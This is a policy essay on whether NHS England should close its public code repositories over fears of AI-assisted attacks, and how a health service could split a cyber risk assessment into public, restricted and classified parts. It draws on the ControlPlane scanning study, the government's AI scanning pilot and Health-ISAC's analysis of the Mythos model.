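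The Government Digital Service accepts that published code helps attackers a little, by reducing guesswork and speeding up analysis, and that AI may increase this help. It considers the effect small compared with the harm from the flaws themselves and from slow repairs. That is plausible, but its guidance cites "user research" and gives no figures. Academic evidence is limited too. *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI*, which the University of Greenwich carried out for the government, screened 14,561 academic records and found 43 that met its criteria. The AI Security Institute could measure the effect directly by having a model attack the same simulated service with and without its source code.

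Kimmich and John, who support open source, found no published threat model for the NHS closure. They call the decision wrong on its own terms, but acknowledge that the guidance is not law and that NHS England has considerable independence from the Cabinet Office in digital matters.

### Two kinds of NHS code

The test gives different results for different repositories. The table compares nhsuk-frontend, a library of design components (such as buttons and forms) for NHS websites, with a hypothetical service that lets general practices read hospital records. Linuxiac's *NHS England May Make Public GitHub Repositories Private Over AI Concerns* reports that nhsuk-frontend was public when the rule appeared.

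| Question | Web design library | Service that handles records |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | A fraudster who wants to imitate an NHS website | A ransomware group or a state that wants the records |
| What does publication add? | Very little, because every visitor's browser already downloads the design | The rules that decide who can see which record, and how the service connects to other systems |
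| How would harm follow? | Patients enter personal details on a false site, which the fraudster could have built without the repository | The attacker finds a mistake in those rules and reads or changes records |
| Result | Keep it open | Keep most of it open; close specific parts if their threat model justifies it |

An attacker might also try to insert malicious code into the library, so that it spreads to every website that uses it. This is a serious risk, but controlling who can change the code is what protects against it, and letting people read the code makes little difference.

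The records service is a harder case. Publishing its access rules could save an attacker weeks of probing, and a single mistake in them could expose many patients' records. But the code contains no patient data, and outside reviewers might find a mistake before an attacker does. A team could reasonably withhold the thresholds that trigger a fraud alert, because an attacker who knew them could stay just below them, but it would be harder to justify withholding the code that displays a letter on a screen.

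Another government department, the housing ministry, recently published the code of a service that manages personal data for Homes for Ukraine, a scheme that finds homes in Britain for Ukrainian refugees. In *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data's code to open source*, Stevens (2026), the lead developer, expects other organisations to save time and money by reusing the code, and accepts that some code may have to stay private for security. It is too early to say whether anyone will misuse the code. In Eden's older example, the NHS published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app during the pandemic. He says that this caused no security incidents, but no attacker then had a model like Mythos.

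A short exception to publishing could be useful when developers fix a serious flaw in software that hospitals install themselves. If the fix appears in a public repository immediately, attackers can study it while hospitals are still arranging to install it. The developers could keep that one change private for two weeks and then publish it. SDLC-8 instead makes withholding the default, so a team has to justify publishing even minor code, such as a button.

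### The ControlPlane study

In November 2026 the security company ControlPlane gave both sides new evidence. Its researcher Chris Nesbitt-Smith used Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models to examine 349 public codebases from 33 British public bodies. He found flaws in about two-thirds of them, according to ITPro's *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*. More than 100 of the flaws were serious. Infobae's *Un investigador usó IA de Anthropic para hallar más de 100 fallas* (2026) reports that he worked on a laptop with models anyone can use.

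The worst case was at the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals in England. Staff had accidentally published a login credential and failed to remove it completely, so it stayed visible for 18 months. Anyone who found it could have read and changed files across the organisation, including personnel records and evidence for planning inquiries. The inspectorate said that its monitoring had detected the researcher, that it fixed the problem within 20 minutes of his report, and that no data breach had occurred.

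Supporters of closure can point out that strangers could not have found this credential in a private repository, and can argue that if one researcher with a laptop can find more than 100 serious flaws, criminals can too. NHS England has many more repositories than its security staff could check by hand in a week, so closing them before checking them might seem prudent.

Opponents can reply that the inspectorate's mistake was to publish a password, and the remedy was to cancel it. A criminal who had copied the password could still have used it after the repository closed. Nesbitt-Smith called closing code without fixing it the "worst case", partly because it could draw attention to the weak points. At the Scottish Government's open data portal, the administrator's key was in code that every visitor's browser downloaded, so a private repository would not have hidden it. ControlPlane reported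 this on 23 June, and the owner retired the portal two days later. Without public code, an outsider might not have found and reported many of the other flaws.

The study examined no closed code, so it can't show whether open code is less secure. The reported examples also come from planning, education and the Scottish Government rather than the NHS. Readers will be much better able to judge the NHS policy if the Government Cyber Coordination Centre publishes the number of serious flaws per codebase when it extends its AI scanning pilot to closed code, using the same method for open and closed code.

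### Who finds a flaw first

Closing code hinders outside researchers as well as attackers, so its effect depends on who would otherwise have found a flaw first. Suppose attackers, outside researchers and the service's own team are all searching for the same flaw, each with a constant chance per day of finding it. If their rates are *a*, *r* and *t*, the chance that a researcher or the team finds it before an attacker is:

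(*r* + *t*) / (*a* + *r* + *t*)

The rates in the table are invented. The last two columns compare a team that searches at a rate of 1 with one that uses AI to search four times as fast.

| Code | Attackers | Researchers | Found first by defenders, team at 1 | Found first by defenders, team at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 2 | 1 | 50% | 71% |
| Private, attackers have no copy | 1 | 0 | 50% | 80% |
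| Private, attackers have a copy | 2 | 0 | 33% | 67% |

If attackers already have the code, closing it leaves defenders worse off because it hinders only the researchers who would have reported the flaw. If attackers have no copy, closing the code can help, but in this example only when the team also searches faster. Whether the code is open or closed, the team's own search makes more difference than closing the code does.

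Most of the repositories NHS England closed had been public, so they resemble the last row. But copies go out of date as developers change the code, so closing a repository could become more useful over time for a service that changes quickly. New code that nobody has copied belongs in the middle row. This is a better argument for SDLC-8 than its critics usually acknowledge, but it applies to a limited amount of code and requires NHS England to search that code itself.

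A temporary closure would therefore make sense if NHS England used the time to scan its repositories, fix any flaws it found and reopen them one by one. The government's pilot suggests that the scanning would be affordable, although staff would need time to check the findings. NHS England does not appear to have published the results of any such work.

### Applying the test to the assessment

Assessors can use the same three questions to decide what to publish about the cyber risk. The attackers are the criminals and states that the assessment describes. For each fact, assessors should ask what it would let an attacker do that was not possible before, and how that could harm a patient.

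For example, if an assessment finds that 40% of trusts have no security staff on duty at night, it should publish the percentage but withhold the list of trusts. Criminals already know that night attacks often work, so the percentage would tell them little, while Parliament could use it to decide whether to fund night cover. A criminal group could use the list to start with the hospitals least likely to respond.

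Totals can also identify individual organisations. If one company does all the laboratory work in a region, a regional figure for unpatched laboratory systems is a figure for that company. Even if the authors leave that region out, a reader can recover the number by subtracting the other regions' figures from the national total. Statisticians who publish health data have the same problem with rare diseases, and they merge small groups until no individual stands out. The authors could require every published figure to cover at least ten organisations, and check that nobody can work out the figure for a smaller group by subtraction.

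### The case for publishing

Many of the people who need the assessment work outside central government, in hospitals, general practices, care homes and suppliers that have to decide which systems to repair and which procedures to practise. A document that reaches all of them will not stay secret for long. If 5,000 organisations received it and each independently had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be more than 99%, compared with about 5% for 50 recipients. Officials should therefore write anything for wide circulation as if attackers will read it.

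Parliament also needs evidence about risk, because it cannot tell from spending figures alone whether the spending is enough. The National Audit Office published the government's estimate that nearly half of its £4.7 billion IT spending in 2019 went on keeping old systems running. Anyone can use that figure to ask whether replacing those systems would be cheaper, and it does not help an attacker. A committee could hear the evidence about risk in private, but its members could not then explain their conclusions to hospitals or voters.

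Publication also lets outsiders correct mistakes. Because Anthropic published its records of the flaws found through Glasswing, an outside analyst could show that maintainers had patched nearly three times as many as one of the records implied. A clinician who reads in a published assessment that a ward can manage for 24 hours without blood results may know that this is wrong. If the assessment were classified, officials would have to find that clinician and obtain security clearance for them before asking about it.

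### Objections to publication

The main objection to publishing an assessment is that it could become a guide for attackers. The PHP emergency of October 2026 shows how quickly they can use specific information. OpenAI said that it had spent two months working with researchers on the flaws before the public announcement. LBC's *'The most severe flaw in software history'* reports that, according to Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, attackers made thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. Even on a cautious reading of these round numbers, the hourly rate rose more than tenfold.

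Secrecy gave developers time to prepare a patch in this case, but it was starting to fail before the announcement. Developers also had to announce the flaws eventually so that people would install the patch. An assessment, by contrast, can report how long hospitals take to install urgent patches without identifying any flaw, and it should never be the first place where a flaw becomes public.

Publication could also alarm patients. Someone who reads that criminals could stop a hospital's laboratory might postpone an appointment or refuse to share medical information. This risk deserves attention, but the government already publishes worst-case scenarios for pandemics and other emergencies, including ranges for the number of deaths. The assessment could reduce the risk by including practical advice for patients next to the estimates, such as to keep a list of their medicines and to call an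 ambulance as usual during an outage. Testing the text on a few hundred patients before publication would show which sentences they misread.

Private warnings can cause alarm too. Kimmich and John think NHS England closed its code because managers without technical training were briefed on what AI could do for attackers but told too little about how to defend against it. Their account is partly inference, and Eden has asked for the internal documents under freedom of information law. If Kimmich and John are right, publishing the briefing would have let specialists challenge it before NHS England closed hundreds of repositories.

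Some of the assessment would be out of date within months whether it was published or classified, but fewer people would be able to notice if it was classified.

### Two published assessments

Two documents from 2026 show how much can safely be public, though neither would meet Abed's request. The first is a paper on Mythos, published in May by the American laboratory company Quest Diagnostics and Health-ISAC, an organisation through which health bodies share information about threats. The second is the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's account of its pilot, in which teams used AI to scan public code.

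Health-ISAC's *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026) summarises the first. It is mainly about the threat. The researchers reported that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws without human help. They expected Chinese firms to match it within 6 to 12 months and similar tools to spread across the internet by mid-to-late 2026. Becker's Hospital Review adds that people with little security training had used the model to produce working exploits overnight.

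The paper's most useful contribution is a comparison with Cobalt Strike, a program that companies use to test their own defences. Criminals have misused it against hospitals and others since it appeared in 2012. Health-ISAC, Microsoft and the program's owner made significant progress against this misuse only in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Health-ISAC*. The comparison suggests that criminals can misuse a tool for a decade before anyone manages to restrict it. The comparison is limited because Anthropic can monitor and block people who use Mythos through its own service, while a seller can't do this to people who use copies of its program.

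The key findings do not include the number of exposed hospital systems, an estimate of harm to patients or the cost of protection. The forecasts have dates but no probabilities. A hospital board could use the paper to understand why the threat had changed, but not to decide how much to spend. Separately, in *Mythos-Like AI Tools Raising Healthcare Cyber Stakes*, Health-ISAC's chief executive, Denise Anderson, told security teams to patch faster and to plan how to take devices offline while they patch.

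The Government Cyber Coordination Centre reported on exposure instead. It published the number of findings, the number of organisations and the number of tokens used, but did not name the organisations. It also described one critical flaw in detail after the department had repaired it. The flaw was in the automated tools around a repository for an important digital service, and could have let an outsider run code there. The description lets developers elsewhere check for the same mistake without revealing to attackers which service had it.

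Later figures cover more of government. CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws* (2026) reports that on 1 December officials confirmed AI tools had found more than 1,300 flaws in 18 departments. The officials also said that the departments had fixed all the critical flaws and that there was no evidence of exploitation. *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie* (Moise, 2026) gives the total as 1,352 flaws in 548 repositories.

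| | Health-ISAC and Quest Diagnostics | Government Cyber Coordination Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Capability, misuse and likely spread of Mythos-like models | Brief background |
| Exposure | No count in the key findings | 407 findings in nine organisations |
| Harm if an attack succeeds | Disruption in general terms | Technical effects, but not the effect on the public |
| Likelihood | Forecasts without probabilities | None |
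| Cost | None in the key findings | £13,000 in tokens, without staff time |

The government could have published more without helping attackers. It did not say how many critical flaws there were or how long they had existed. An average of 75 flaws per department could mean 75 trivial mistakes or 75 ways to steal personal data. A breakdown by severity and age would let Parliament tell the difference. It would not lead attackers to an unfixed critical flaw, because the departments have fixed them all.

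### A public text, a restricted annex and a classified part

A health service could divide its assessment into a public part, a part for the organisations that run or supply clinical services, and a part for officials with security clearance.

| Subject | Public text | Restricted annex for operators | Classified part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Types of attacker, their aims, and the likelihood of an attack | Signs of current intrusions that security teams should look for | Intelligence sources and operations against named groups |
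| AI models | Test results and the conditions of each test | Flaws that scans have found in the operator's software, with temporary protections | Working attacks, and results that would reveal how to repeat them |
| Exposure | National patching times and totals for unsupported equipment, by clinical service | The operator's own vulnerable machines and overdue repairs | The full map of shared systems whose loss would stop many hospitals |
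| Patient harm | Expected harm from outages of different lengths | Local fallback arrangements and the time each ward can manage | Weaknesses in plans to treat military casualties |
| Money | The owner, sum, deadline and measure of success for each programme | The order of repairs at each site | Spending that would reveal an intelligence operation |

Each operator should receive its own version of the annex. A trust's version needs the trust's own results, the relevant results for its suppliers and a comparison with similar trusts that does not name them. If a trust leaks its version, attackers learn about that trust and perhaps a few suppliers, but not the whole country. A general practice might need only two pages on its record system, its telephones and who to call at night.

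Security organisations already use the Traffic Light Protocol to label how widely information may be shared. Red is for named recipients only, amber is for people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know, and green is for the wider community. White, which newer versions call "clear", means that anyone may share the document. Health-ISAC's *2025 Health Sector Cyber Threat Landscape* (2025) has this label on its cover. Most of the annex would be amber. A label cannot guarantee that a document will not leak, so details that could endanger patients across the country should stay in the classified part.

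Withholding the names of the companies that supply large hospitals would achieve little, because hospitals usually publish their contracts. It would be more dangerous to publish that a laboratory and its backup depend on the same data centre, because an attacker could use this information to stop both. The laboratory's managers must know about it, so it belongs in their annex, while the public text can give the number of regions with the same problem.

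Secrecy could also protect officials from embarrassment, so someone outside the health service should check what they withhold. The National Audit Office could examine the annexes, and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee could examine the classified part. The public text should list the subjects officials have withheld, give a reason for each in general terms, and set a date for reviewing each decision. Its conclusions must match those of the classified part. If secret intelligence leads officials to think an attack is much more likely, they should raise the public probability, even if they can't explain why.

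Information should move into the public text when it stops being dangerous. Once every trust has repaired a flaw, the health service can publish what it was and how long the repairs took. It could set a 90-day limit for ordinary software so that a slow trust could not delay publication indefinitely, and extend the limit if disclosure would put patients at immediate risk. For medical devices that will never get a patch, the public text could give the number still in use each year, and the model names could stay in the annex until hospitals have replaced the devices or separated them from the network.
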